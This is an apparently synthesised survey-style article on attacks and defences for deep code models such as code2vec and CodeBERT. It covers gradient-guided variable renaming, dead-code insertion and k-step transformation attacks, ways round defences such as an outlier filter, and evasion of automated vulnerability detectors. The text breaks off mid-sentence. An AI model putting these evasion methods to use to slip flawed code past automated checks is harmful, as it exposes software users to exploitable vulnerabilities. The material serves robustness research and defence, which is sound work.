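# Attack and defence cycles in the robustness of deep code models

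## Code models, semantics-preserving transformations and how robustness is measured

A deep code model is a neural network that takes source code as input. Some models flag exploitable functions; others find duplicated code, suggest names for functions, or write one-line descriptions of them. A model is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct when the input is edited in ways that should not affect them. Many edits, such as renaming a variable or adding a line that never executes, do not change what a program does, but since about 2019 researchers have shown that such edits can reverse a model's answer. Others have retrained models to withstand these edits, and later attacks have broken some of the retrained models.

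The weakness matters most where nobody checks the model's output by hand. If a company runs a vulnerability detector automatically on every change to its software, anyone who can make the detector miss a flaw by renaming a variable can get dangerous code through. Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, a review of 45 papers that test code models with behaviour-preserving edits. Their search ended in September 2024, and their counts give a fair picture of which models and edits researchers had studied by then.

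### Inputs, outputs and models

*Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a code model as a function $f_\theta$ from source code to an output space, where $\theta$ stands for all the trained weights. The outputs depend on the task.

A vulnerability detector usually takes one function as input and outputs the probability that it contains an exploitable flaw. The common test bed is Devign, a set of 27,318 hand-labelled C functions from the machine emulator QEMU and the video toolkit FFmpeg. In *CodeXGLUE*, a benchmark of ten code tasks, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) reported that their best model labelled 62.08% of Devign functions correctly, only 2.7 points more than an older recurrent network. Many robustness results therefore start from a detector that was already wrong on more than a third of its inputs.

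Clone detection is the task of deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Scores on this task are far higher. The same model reached an F1 score of 96.5 out of 100 on BigCloneBench, a set of Java pairs. (F1 combines the share of reported clones that are real with the share of real clones that are reported.) But the roughly 1.7 million pairs in that version of the dataset come from only 9,134 fragments, so each fragment recurs many times, and the score probably overstates how well the model handles unfamiliar code.

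Code summarisation takes a function and returns a sentence in English. Lu and colleagues used the first paragraph of each function's documentation as the reference answer and scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the two texts share.

Four models recur in the literature. Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) trained code2vec on 14 million Java methods. It parses a method into a syntax tree, turns paths between the tree's leaves into vectors, and predicts the method's name from a weighted average of them. CodeBERT (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020), which produced the Devign and BigCloneBench scores above, reads code as a sequence of tokens. It has 125 million parameters and was pre-trained on functions in six languages, partly by predicting the 15% of tokens that were hidden. CodeGPT, which Lu and colleagues based on the design of GPT-2, predicts the next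 token and so suits code completion. CodeT5 pairs an encoder with a decoder, so it can both classify code and write it. One of its pre-training tasks hides every identifier (any name the programmer chose) and trains the model to restore them. *A Syntax-Guided Multi-Task Learning Approach for Turducken-Style Code Generation* (2023) traces this idea to code obfuscation.

General-purpose large language models can now do all of these tasks from a written instruction, but robustness researchers have been slow to study them. In the review by Asgari and colleagues, CodeBERT is the most tested model, with 15 studies. Of the papers reviewed, 62% test encoder-only models and 27% test decoder-only models, the type that includes the GPT models.

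All these models take in the programmer's names along with the structure of the code, and there is direct evidence that they rely on the names. Lu and colleagues replaced function and variable names in Python code with neutral placeholders and measured how well CodeBERT could still find the function that matched an English query. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right function always comes first, fell from 0.869 to 0.507. This drop shows how much someone might be able to change the output by editing names, even though no attacker chose these placeholders. It does not prove a defect, since names are legitimate evidence of what a function is for and a human searcher would miss them too.

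### Edits that leave behaviour unchanged

A semantics-preserving transformation is an edit to a program that should not change what the program does. Take this C function, which returns the gap between the largest and smallest number in a list:

```c
int range(int *values, int n) {
    int low = values[0];
    int high = values[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++) {
        if (values[i] < low)  low = values[i];
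        if (values[i] > high) high = values[i];
    }
    return high - low;
}
```

Four edits, each of which applies to the original, look like this:

```c
/* Renaming: low becomes buffer, high becomes count, at every use */
int buffer = values[0];
int count = values[0];

/* Dead code: the condition is never true */
if (0) { printf("done"); }

/* Rewritten loop: for becomes while */
int i = 1;
while (i < n) {
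    if (values[i] < low)  low = values[i];
    if (values[i] > high) high = values[i];
    i++;
}

/* Reordering: neither line depends on the other */
int high = values[0];
int low = values[0];
```

The function is flawed because it reads `values[0]` even when the list is empty. A detector that flags the original for this reason should also flag all four edited versions, which still have the flaw. If it flags the original but passes an edited version, that version is an adversarial example, an input deliberately edited to make the model err without changing the correct answer.

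Each edit preserves the program's behaviour only under certain conditions. The new names must not already be in use. The loop rewrite is safe here because the loop body contains no `continue` statement, which would skip `i++` and leave the program running for ever. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists sixteen common rules. Some of them, such as widening an `int` to a `long`, preserve behaviour only while the numbers stay within bounds.

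Researchers have used some of these edits far more than others. Asgari and colleagues counted 121 distinct transformations, but renaming appears in 86.5% of the studies, dead code in 64.5% and changes to control flow, such as the loop rewrite, in 58%. Edits that swap one library call for an equivalent one appear in 6%. Renaming is common partly because a tool can rename a variable safely with little analysis. Renaming and dead code also give an attacker more options, and so a better chance that one works. A variable can take any unused name, and a dead branch can hold almost any text, including fragments copied from a program with a different label, whereas a `for` loop has only a handful of equivalent forms.

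Much of the theory of adversarial examples comes from image classifiers, and only part of it applies to code. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can slightly change every pixel in whichever direction raises the model's error and still have an image. A program is "a discrete object", as Alon and colleagues put it, with no token halfway between `low` and `high`. The network converts each token into a vector, and the attacker can compute which way to push that vector, but the result will generally match no token, so the attacker still has to pick a real name and try it. The edited program must also parse and behave as before, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it will. Renaming a variable in thirty places preserves the program's behaviour, while changing `<` to `<=` can introduce a bug.

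Researchers can limit an attack on an image model by setting the largest permitted change to a pixel, whereas they limit an attack on a code model with a list of permitted transformation rules. Chen and colleagues' glossary describes adversarial examples as typically imperceptible to humans, which fits images better than code. Edits to code preserve the program's behaviour but often change its appearance. For example, anyone who opens the file can see an added `if (0)` block.

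### What the attacker knows

*A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses "threat model" to mean a set of assumptions about an attacker's knowledge and capabilities. It separates evasion attacks, which edit the input of a trained model, from poisoning attacks, which corrupt the model's training. Work on semantics-preserving edits mostly concerns evasion.

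In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute gradients, which show how a small change in each token's vector would affect the error. The attacker can use them to find the names that matter most and to choose replacements. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. If these include a confidence score, the attacker can hide one identifier at a time, measure how far the score drops, and focus on the names that change it. A yes-or-no output gives the attacker less information.

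A transfer attack requires no contact with the target during the search. The attacker edits programs until they fool a substitute model and then submits them to the real one, in the hope that it errs on the same inputs. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker can sometimes build the substitute by querying a model through its public interface and training an approximate copy, on which white-box methods then work. (Asgari and colleagues use "transfer-based" differently, for attacks that copy features from one program into another.)

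Measured robustness depends as much on the attacker's search effort as on the attacker's access to the model. Many of the studies in their review use what they call one-pass techniques, which apply a fixed or random set of edits without using the model's response. Others use genetic algorithms, which keep the variants that lower the model's confidence and recombine them over many rounds. A model can withstand random renaming and still fail against such a search, so a robustness figure means little without a description of the search used.

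### Adversarial training and regularisation

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average error as small as possible. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, slightly simplified, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

where $x$ is a program, $y$ its correct answer, $D$ the distribution from which the training examples come, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over that distribution, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the output $f_\theta(x)$ departs from $y$. Nothing in this expression mentions edited programs. Adversarial training puts them in:

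$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{x'\in T(x)} L(f_\theta(x'),\,y)\,\Big]$$

Here $T(x)$ is the set of all programs that the permitted edits can produce from $x$, including $x$ itself, and $x'$ is one member of that set. In this min-max objective, the inner maximisation finds the edited version on which the current model does worst, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that version.

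Nobody can compute the inner step exactly for code. The function `range` has five variables and parameters, and if each can take any of 10,000 names, there are about $10^{20}$ ways to rename them, even before adding dead code. Researchers therefore approximate the maximum with an attack and train on the examples it finds. Some rerun the attack during training so that the examples reflect the current weights. Others run it once, add the results to the training data and fine-tune, which takes much less compute but trains the model against the weaknesses of an earlier version. Either way, the training covers only the edits that one attack found, which may not include the edit that gives the maximum in the formula. Pan and colleagues list limited adaptability to new attacks among the drawbacks of adversarial training, along with the compute it requires and a tendency to overfit.

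Robustness regularisation keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,L(f_\theta(x),\,y) \;+\; \lambda\, d\big(g_\theta(x),\,g_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The edited program $x'$ again comes from $T(x)$, chosen either at random or by an attack. $g_\theta$ is the quantity the designer wants to keep stable, either the model's output probabilities or an internal vector that represents the program. $d$ measures the distance between $g_\theta(x)$ and $g_\theta(x')$, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight of that distance relative to the task loss.

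The penalty does not depend on $y$. It measures only how closely the model's outputs for $x$ and $x'$ agree, so a model that is wrong about $x$ can still have a low penalty if it makes the same error on $x'$. A network that returns the same output for every program has a penalty of zero. The task loss prevents that collapse, and $\lambda$ controls how much accuracy the designer gives up for consistency.

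### Counting successes and failures

Three figures describe how a classifier fares under attack. Suppose a test set holds $N$ programs, the model labels $C$ of them correctly before any edit, and the attack turns $F$ of those $C$ into errors. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{F}{C}, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \frac{C-F}{N}$$

The attack success rate (ASR) excludes programs that the model got wrong before the attack. Robust accuracy counts every program and equals clean accuracy multiplied by $(1-\text{ASR})$.

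Suppose a detector labels 640 of 1,000 functions correctly, and an attack flips 576 of those labels. Clean accuracy is 64%, the attack success rate (ASR) is 576/640, or 90%, and robust accuracy is 64/1,000, or 6.4%. If the model is then hardened and labels only 550 functions correctly, of which the attack flips 490, the ASR falls to 89.1%. A paper could report that as progress, even though clean accuracy has fallen to 55% and robust accuracy to 6.0%.

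Robust accuracy can mislead as well. A detector that labels every function safe has an ASR of zero, and its robust accuracy equals the share of safe functions in the test set, which may be half or more. On a task like Devign, where real models beat crude guessing by a modest margin, readers need the clean accuracy and the error rates for each label to interpret a high robust accuracy.

Code summaries and function names often have no single correct answer for an attack to flip, so researchers report the drop in BLEU or F1, or count an attack as successful when the score falls below a set threshold. These figures are hard to compare with an ASR from a yes-or-no task. Reporting varies even within the same task. Asgari and colleagues found more than sixty metric labels in the 45 papers they reviewed, including several names for ASR, and few of the papers gave confidence intervals.

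Metamorphic testing can be used without labels. It compares the model's output on a program with its output on an edited version and records a failure whenever the two differ. This makes it easy to use on unlabelled code, but without the correct answers it cannot determine whether a change in output made the answer wrong or corrected it.

### One turn of the cycle, and the tests that follow a defence

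A cycle begins when researchers choose a model and a set of permitted edits, search for edits that make the model fail, and report a high attack success rate (ASR). They or another group then harden the model, often by training it on the successful edits, and report a lower ASR. Later, someone uses a stronger search or a different kind of edit, and the ASR rises again. How well the lower ASR reflected the model's robustness depends on how the defenders obtained it.

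The method that needs the least computation is a fixed adversarial test set. Researchers generate adversarial examples once, usually against the undefended model, and reuse them on defended ones. Every defence faces the same inputs, and anyone can repeat the comparison. The result is best read as an upper limit on robust accuracy for the functions the set covers, because it only measures whether attacks on the old model transfer to the new one. In the invented case, the set would be the 576 edited functions that fooled the original detector, which the search chose for their effect on the old weights. If a retrained detector labels 500 of them correctly, it has corrected 87% of those errors, but a fresh search might find other names that fool it just as easily as the old ones fooled the original.

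In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack for the defended model and runs it against that model. Rerunning an old attack on the new weights is only partly adaptive, because the search responds to the defended model but may not account for how the defence works. For example, if a detector replaces all variable names with placeholders before classifying code, a renaming attack will always fail, but an attacker who knew about the placeholders would insert dead code instead. Surviving an adaptive attack is a much harder test, though a cleverer attacker may still defeat the defence. Only certified robustness, a proof that no edit within a stated limit can change the model's answer, would rule that out.

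An unseen-transformation test uses kinds of edit that were absent from the defence's training. For instance, a model trained on renamed variables might be tested on rewritten loops. The test is meant to show whether the model has learned to ignore irrelevant differences in general or has only got used to one kind of edit. This is separate from whether the attack is adaptive. Researchers can apply unfamiliar edits at random, without a search, or search thoroughly for weaknesses in the defended model using only the edits it trained on. A defence may do well on either test and badly on the other.

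## Renaming variables to mislead code2vec, and the first defences

Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, attacked code2vec, the network that predicts a Java method's name from its body. Uri Alon had led the work on code2vec. In their opening example, code2vec predicts the name `sort` for a method that sorts an array, with 98.5% confidence. After they rename the parameter `array` to `ttypes`, it predicts `contains` with 99.97% confidence, although the method still sorts. They found the name `ttypes` with a white-box technique called Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs (DAMP).

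### How a gradient picks a variable name

DAMP keeps the network's weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with the input. But a variable name enters the network as an integer, its position in a vocabulary, and the derivative with respect to that integer is zero almost everywhere. Yefet and colleagues therefore write the name as a one-hot vector $\bar v$, which has one entry for every name in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the current name and 0 everywhere else. The network then gets the name's embedding (the vector that represents it) by multiplying $\bar v$ with the table of embeddings, an operation that has a useful derivative.

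In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance. Call it $y_{\text{bad}}$. DAMP treats it as the correct answer and takes a step that lowers the loss:

$$v' = \bar v - \eta\,\nabla_{\bar v}\,L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y_{\text{bad}}\big)$$

In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, so DAMP uses the true answer $y$ and takes a step that raises the loss:

$$v' = \bar v + \eta\,\nabla_{\bar v}\,L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)$$

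Here $\eta$ is the step size. The result $v'$ has some value for every name in the vocabulary, so it is no longer one-hot, and DAMP takes the name with the largest value.

The chain rule shows why this works. If $E_i$ is the embedding of name $i$ and $e$ the embedding of the current name, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar v_i} = E_i \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

A single gradient computation thus gives every name in the vocabulary a score, which estimates how much the loss would change if that name replaced the current one. The estimate can be inaccurate because gradients describe very small changes, and swapping one name for another is a large change. Yang and colleagues describe a related attack that divides the estimated change by the distance between the two embeddings, so that a name does not score well merely because its embedding is far away.

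Because the estimate can be wrong, DAMP makes the replacement, runs the model on the renamed program and checks its prediction. If the attack has not succeeded, DAMP computes a new gradient from the new name and tries again. For code2vec, the search kept the two best names at each step and ran for two steps, so it tried at most six new names per variable. The whole search took at most a few seconds.

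DAMP can also leave the existing names alone and instead declare an unused variable at the end of the method, searching for its name in the same way. Declaring `upperhexdigits` in the sorting method changes the prediction to `escape`. Yefet and colleagues concede that removing unused variables before running the model would seem to stop this, but reply that detecting unreachable code is undecidable in general. However, an ordinary compiler check can find a local variable that nothing reads, so an attacker would also have to add a fake use of the variable.

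### Success rates on Java and C#

The Java data came from 9,500 popular GitHub projects containing more than 16 million methods, and 300 of the projects served as the test set. Yefet and colleagues dropped methods without variables or parameters and attacked only the remaining methods that code2vec had named correctly. They report robustness, the share of these methods on which the attack fails, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 100% minus their figure.

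Untargeted renaming succeeded on 94% of the methods. Random names from the vocabulary succeeded on 66% with the same number of tries, so an attacker could exploit much of the weakness without gradients. Adding the unused variable succeeded on about 77%, against 45% when its name was random. The authors suggest that this attack is less effective because the unused variable's name occurs in one place, while a renamed variable may occur in many.

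For targeted attacks, they drew ten method names at random from the common ones and tried to make code2vec predict each in turn. The 89% success rate in their abstract is for renaming with the easiest target, `mergeFrom`. The rate was 17% for `clear` and averaged about 39% over the ten targets. A crude statistical attack did surprisingly well, beating DAMP on four of the ten targets, including `mergeFrom`. It picks the variable name that has the largest share of its training occurrences in methods with the target name. Code2vec had evidently learned to associate certain variable names with certain method names, and counting occurrences in the training data was often enough to exploit this.

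The C# experiments used a different task, in which the model fills in one blanked-out variable use in a program from at most five candidates. A wrong choice still compiles, so it is a real bug. Yefet and colleagues attacked two graph neural networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, which represent a program as nodes and pass information along the edges between them. Both process names letter by letter, so DAMP could use any string as a new name. In one case it renamed a local variable from `destination` to `scsqbhj`, and GGNN then filled a blank in a different method with `SourceType` instead of `DestinationType`.

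Untargeted attacks succeeded on 42% of GGNN's correct answers and 16% of GNN-FiLM's, while random letter changes succeeded on fewer than 5% for either network. These rates do not show that graph networks are more robust than code2vec, because code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names, which gives an attack far more possible wrong answers, and because DAMP could rename only variables that were neither the right answer nor the target in the C# task.

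An attacker without access to the model's gradients would need to build an imitation of the model and transfer adversarial examples from it, which Yefet and colleagues consider realistic. But they found no significant evidence that examples transfer between models trained on the same data, for instance from GNN-FiLM to GGNN. An imitation trained on the target's outputs might match the target more closely than those two networks match each other. Code2vec, GGNN and GNN-FiLM all predate the large pre-trained models, and the attack's success rates against them are now mainly of historical interest.

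### Defences for code2vec

Yefet and colleagues tried their defences on code2vec only. The table gives untargeted success rates, converted from their robustness figures.

| Defence | F1 on unedited code | ASR, renaming | ASR, unused variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94.0% | 77.2% |
| Names removed at test time | 80.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Names removed in training and at test time | 90.4 | 0% | 0% |
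| Outlier filter | 97.9 | 25.7% | 3.3% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 31.2% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.1 | 86.4% | 68.9% |
| Vocabulary of 10,000 names | 92.7 | 93.4% | 68.9% |
| Vocabulary of 50,000 names | 98.0 | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| Vocabulary of 100,000 names | 99.0 | 97.4% | 80.4% |

The undefended model's F1 of 100 is an artefact, because the test set holds only methods that this model named correctly. A retrained network will get some of these methods wrong and may correctly name others that the original missed, but the test set leaves those others out. The results therefore probably overstate somewhat how much retraining reduced performance.

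**Removing the names.** The simplest defence replaces every variable name with one placeholder. If this happens only at test time, code2vec loses 20 points of F1 because it has learned to rely on the names. A network trained on placeholders from the start loses about 10. Renaming variables cannot affect either model. Inserting an unused declaration still changes the syntax tree, but the attacker can no longer choose its name, and the measured success rate was zero.

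**Outlier filtering.** The outlier filter needs no retraining. It is based on the idea that an adversarial name will look out of place beside the other names and literals in the method. For each variable, the filter computes the distance between the name's embedding and the average embedding of those other names and literals. If the largest distance exceeds a threshold $\sigma$, the filter replaces that variable's name with the placeholder. Yefet and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 2.7 on validation data, where the filter stopped about three-quarters of untargeted renamings and lowered F1 by 2%. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also masks more non-adversarial names.

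Their test assumed that the attacker could read code2vec but had no access to the filter. An attacker who knew of it would change the search. If $\mu$ is the average embedding of the other symbols, the attacker would look for

$$\min_{v'}\; L\big(f_\theta(x_{v\to v'}),\,y_{\text{bad}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert E_{v'}-\mu\rVert_2 \le \sigma$$

where $x_{v\to v'}$ is the program with $v$ renamed to $v'$. In practice this means discarding every candidate name beyond the threshold and taking the best of the rest. There is also a cheaper trick. The filter masks only the most distant variable, so the attacker could add an unused variable with an even stranger name, let the filter remove that one, and keep the harmful name. The paper tested neither option, and its rule of one edit per program excludes the decoy altogether.

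Their results for individual targets suggest that the constrained search would often succeed. For the target `load`, renaming worked on 44% of methods without the filter and 40% with it. The names that push code2vec towards `load` are presumably close enough to ordinary code to pass the filter, even though nobody had chosen them for that. For `mergeFrom`, however, the filter cut the success rate from 90% to almost nothing, so how well the filter works depends heavily on which wrong answer the attacker wants.

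Yefet and colleagues used adversarial training, adding the loss on a renamed copy of each program to the ordinary loss. They made each copy with a single step of the untargeted attack, which made training about three times slower. Untargeted renaming then succeeded on 31% of methods instead of 94%, and F1 fell by 5 points. They do not state whether they reran DAMP on the retrained network or reused names found on the original one. If they reused names, the 31% may understate how often a new attack on the retrained network would succeed.

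Fine-tuning took less computation than adversarial training but worked much worse. The network was trained normally, then given one pass over only adversarial versions of the training programs. F1 fell by 15 points, and renaming still succeeded on 86% of methods. For the target `run`, the success rate of the unused-variable attack rose from 22% to 43%. Adversarial training may have worked better because it also included the original programs.

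**Shrinking the vocabulary.** The last defence trained code2vec on frequent names only, since the network sees those often enough to learn stable embeddings, and replaced rarer names with the placeholder. With 50,000 or 100,000 names, renaming succeeded slightly more often than against the undefended model. Cutting the vocabulary to 10,000 lowered F1 by 7 points and gave almost no protection, so rare names were evidently not the main source of the weakness.

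### Abstaining, and reading less of the program

Bielik and Vechev's concurrent paper, *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (2020), studied type inference for JavaScript and TypeScript. The model predicts the type of the expression at a given position in a program, choosing from nine labels such as number, string, and function that returns a boolean. The data came from 3,000 programs, split equally between training, validation and testing, with about 121,000 predictions in the test set.

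Their list of edits was longer than DAMP's and included renaming variables and object fields, adding side-effect-free expressions, wrapping an expression in a conditional or an array access, and adding parameters to functions. Some edits changed the program's behaviour, such as replacing 2 with 7 or `true` with `false`. These replacements are fair in this task because the type stays the same, but they could not be used to test a vulnerability detector.

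Across five network designs, ordinary training gave 83% to 89% accuracy, but only 45% to 52% of predictions stayed correct under every edit tried. Adversarial training alone helped little, adding 7 points for a recurrent network, 5.8 for GGNN and 0.2 for the weakest of the graph networks. Bielik and Vechev attribute this to the amount of code the networks read. When a prediction depends on a whole file, an edit anywhere in the file can affect it. They therefore added two more components.

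The first lets the model abstain. They give it an extra label for "no answer" and train it with the loss

$$-\log\big(o\,p_y + p_{\text{abstain}}\big)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct type, $p_{\text{abstain}}$ the probability of abstaining, and $o$ a weight. Training starts with $o$ equal to the number of labels, so that a correct answer pays far better than abstaining, and then lowers it gradually. At $o=1$ a correct answer and an abstention cost the same, and the model pays only for probability placed on wrong types. After training, a threshold on $p_{\text{abstain}}$ determines when the model answers, and the designers set it to reach the accuracy they want.

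The other component removes parts of the input. Bielik and Vechev turn the program into a graph whose edges follow the syntax tree and link uses of the same variable. In a graph network, a node can influence a prediction only if a path of edges connects it to the place of the prediction. They use gradients to find which nodes matter for each prediction. An optimiser then searches for the smallest set of edge kinds that still connects those nodes to the place of the prediction, and they remove all other edges. In their example, the return type of a `parseInt` call should depend on the function's name and the fact that it has two arguments, so they remove the edges that would let the name of the variable passed in affect the prediction. Renaming cannot change which edges remain, because the choice depends on the kinds of node at either end and not on names, but an attacker might add code that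 creates new edges of a kind the model keeps.

The full method alternates pruning with adversarial training to produce one model, then repeats the process to produce the next. Each model predicts types only where its confidence is high. The method adds those types to the program as annotations and trains the next model on the remaining cases. A single model predicted types for 17–20% of the cases, and a chain of seven or eight models did so for about 30%.

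When they required perfect accuracy on the training data, their best chain, built on a graph version of the transformer (GNT), was right on 99.93% of the test cases it answered and had a robustness of 99.98%. But the robustness measure counts an abstention as a success, and this chain abstained on about 70% of cases before any edits. Among the cases it answered correctly, 90% stayed correct under every edit, and in the other 10% some edit made it abstain. So only about 26% of all test cases were answered correctly and stayed correct under every tested edit. Abstention protects users from wrong types, but it also lets an attacker stop the model from answering. How much that matters depends on how the unanswered cases are handled.

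The more useful comparison uses a final model that must answer every input. For GGNN, accuracy was 87.7%, a point higher than with ordinary training, and robustness rose from 52.1% to 67.0%. With no abstentions, robustness equals robust accuracy, which implies that the ASR fell from about 40% to 24%. Adversarial training alone had reached 57.9% robustness, so most of the gain came from pruning and the chain of models. For GNT, the method raised robustness from 47.4% to 62.3% but lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. An earlier abstract of *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (2020) reported 84% robustness at 88% accuracy, and the final paper does not explain the difference.

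The test was stricter than the one for the outlier filter in one respect, because Bielik and Vechev ran their search on the defended models. They tried 1,300 modifications per prediction, compared with 20 in training, but chose them at random. They discuss gradient-guided search in an appendix but did not use it in the experiments. On code2vec, gradients had raised the success rate of renaming from 66% to 94%, so 67.0% is best read as an upper estimate for GGNN. They also note that some pruned inputs are small enough to check every valid renaming, which would certify the robustness of those predictions, but they left that as an extension.

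### Loops, reordering and other edits left untested

Both of DAMP's edits work by choosing a single name. Yefet and colleagues left out reordered statements and swapped operators because such edits have no gradient to follow, which rules out targeted attacks, and because many structural edits need deeper analysis to be safe. Untargeted attacks could still have used them with a random search. Because these edits were not tested, the zeros in the table apply only to names. A code2vec trained without names can rely only on the program's structure, so it may well be more sensitive than the original to a rewritten loop. The omission matters because Yang and colleagues, in a 2024 survey of the field, report that code models are most sensitive to structural edits.

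Bielik and Vechev did include structural edits, but they trained and tested on the same list of edits, which did not include rewriting loops or reordering statements. They also give one robustness figure for all edits together, so a reader cannot tell whether the gain came mostly from renaming. The chains trained for perfect accuracy still failed on some test programs, and Bielik and Vechev traced these failures to code structures that appeared neither in the training programs nor among the edits. They call their list "far from exhaustive". The obvious next step was to train against several kinds of structural edit, applied one after another to the same program.

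## Adversarial training against sequences of program transformations

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, trained two models against sequences of program transformations. Their attacker might rename a parameter, add a dead branch and then unroll a loop, and a later edit can act on code that an earlier one created. The models predicted a function's name from its body, the same task code2vec performs, for programs in Java and Python. The simpler model, seq2seq, reads a function as a sequence of tokens and writes the name word by word. The other, code2seq, also reads paths through the syntax tree, as code2vec does.

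### The k-adversary

The attacker has eight transformations. Three rename local variables, parameters or object fields. Another replaces `true` or `false` with an equivalent comparison, such as `"a" == "a"`. The remaining four insert a print statement, insert dead code, wrap code in a try-catch block, and unroll a `while` loop once. Inserting a print statement does not strictly preserve behaviour, since the edited program prints something that the original does not. Most of the eight have a free parameter that the attacker sets, such as the new name or the text to print.

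Write $t(x,a)$ for the program that results from applying transformation $t$ to program $x$ with parameter $a$. A k-adversary is an attacker who may apply up to $k$ transformations in a row and choose every parameter, and who can therefore produce any program of the form

$$x' = t_j\big(\dots t_2(t_1(x,a_1),a_2)\dots,a_j\big), \qquad j \le k$$

Let $T_k(x)$ be the set of these programs, including $x$. A model is k-robust on $x$ if it answers correctly on every program in $T_k(x)$. A model that is 5-robust on a program is therefore also 1-robust on it, but a 1-robust model may not be 5-robust. Training uses the min-max objective from the first section, with $T_k(x)$ as the set of permitted programs.

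### How many programs the inner maximum covers

The C function `range` from the first section has five names that a programmer chose. Suppose that each of them can take any of 1,000 other names. Suppose also that the attacker can insert one statement at each of three points, and that each inserted statement contains one free word from a list of 1,000. The function then has eight places to edit, and the number of candidate programs with exactly $k$ edited places is

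$$\binom{8}{k}\cdot 1000^k$$

The last column of the table assumes that the model can process 1,000 programs per second.

| Edited places | Candidate programs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 8 seconds |
| 2 | 28 million | 8 hours |
| 3 | 56 billion | 1.8 years |
| 5 | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.8 million years |
| 8 | 10²⁴ | 32 trillion years |

Renaming all five variables gives $10^{15}$ programs, and filling the three insertion points multiplies that by a billion. Excluding programs where two variables share a name would lower these totals only slightly. An attacker limited to one edit could try every option, but adversarial training needs a new search for every program on every pass through the data, because the model's weights keep changing. For 150,000 functions, even the eight-second search would add two weeks to each pass.

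Ramakrishnan and colleagues show that the k-adversary's problem is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers do not expect to find a fast method that always works for such problems. The large number of candidates would not be enough to show this, since navigation software quickly finds the shortest of an astronomical number of routes by exploiting the structure of route planning. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020), a paper on identifying programmers by their style, likewise concludes that the inner maximisation is in general infeasible for attackers who transform code. It adds that these attacks are considerably slower than the fast approximate attacks available for images, and that the number of attacks that training requires grows with the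 number of weight updates.

### Program sketches

Ramakrishnan and colleagues make the search manageable by separating the shape of an edit from the words in it. They first pick a sequence of transformations and apply it with the parameters left blank. The result is a program sketch, an incomplete program with holes. Renaming `low` in `range` and then adding a dead branch gives this sketch:

```c
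int range(int *values, int n) {
    int HOLE_1 = values[0];
    int high = values[0];
    if (0) { int HOLE_2 = 0; }
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++) {
        if (values[i] < HOLE_1) HOLE_1 = values[i];
        if (values[i] > high)   high = values[i];
    }
    return high - HOLE_1;
}
```

Any valid choice of names for the two holes produces a program that behaves like the original. The attacker puts temporary tokens in the holes, runs the model, and uses the gradient to score every possible replacement, much as DAMP does for a single variable. If hole $h$ currently has embedding $e_h$ and the attacker fills it with token $i_h$, the estimated change in the loss is

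$$\Delta L \approx \sum_h \,(E_{i_h} - e_h)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_h}$$

Each hole contributes its own term to the sum, so the attacker can pick the best token for each hole separately. With five holes and 1,000 tokens, that means comparing 5,000 scores instead of $10^{15}$ combinations. Because this method treats the holes as independent, the attacker will miss pairs of tokens that are harmless alone but misleading together, since both tokens get low scores.

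The gradient helps only to choose the words that fill a sketch, because it cannot rank sketches that have not been built. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore sample transformation sequences at random, fill in the resulting sketches, and train on the completed program with the highest loss. When they let the attacker sample more sequences per program at test time, the F1 of the predicted names fell further, so results from a small number of samples overstate robustness.

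An alternative to this method is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training programs without searching for the ones that are hardest for the model. In the published version of *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Henkel, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), adversarial training beat augmentation in every evaluation, so even an approximate search is worth the extra computation. The paper also reports that code2seq was harder to make robust than seq2seq and had weaknesses that seq2seq lacked. One plausible reason is that inserting a statement changes the syntax tree, and with it some of the paths that code2seq takes as input.

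Henkel and colleagues also tested the hardened models on unfamiliar data. The models outperformed ordinary ones on programs from other sources, which suggests that they had learned something more general than how to withstand a particular set of edits. But they were not clearly better on programs in a different language from the training data.

### Choosing where to edit

The obvious weakness of this attack was that it chose edits at random. An attacker who randomly edits one of the eight places in the example has a one-in-eight chance of picking the best one. In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) set out to choose the place deliberately. They call each place where an edit could go a site, and they split the attacker's task into site selection, which determines which sites to edit, and site perturbation, which determines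 which token to put at each of them.

They represent a program as a sequence of one-hot vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, one per token, with extra positions for statements that the attacker could insert. A variable $z_i$ is 1 if the attacker edits position $i$ and 0 otherwise, and a one-hot vector $u_i$ specifies the replacement token. The edited program is then

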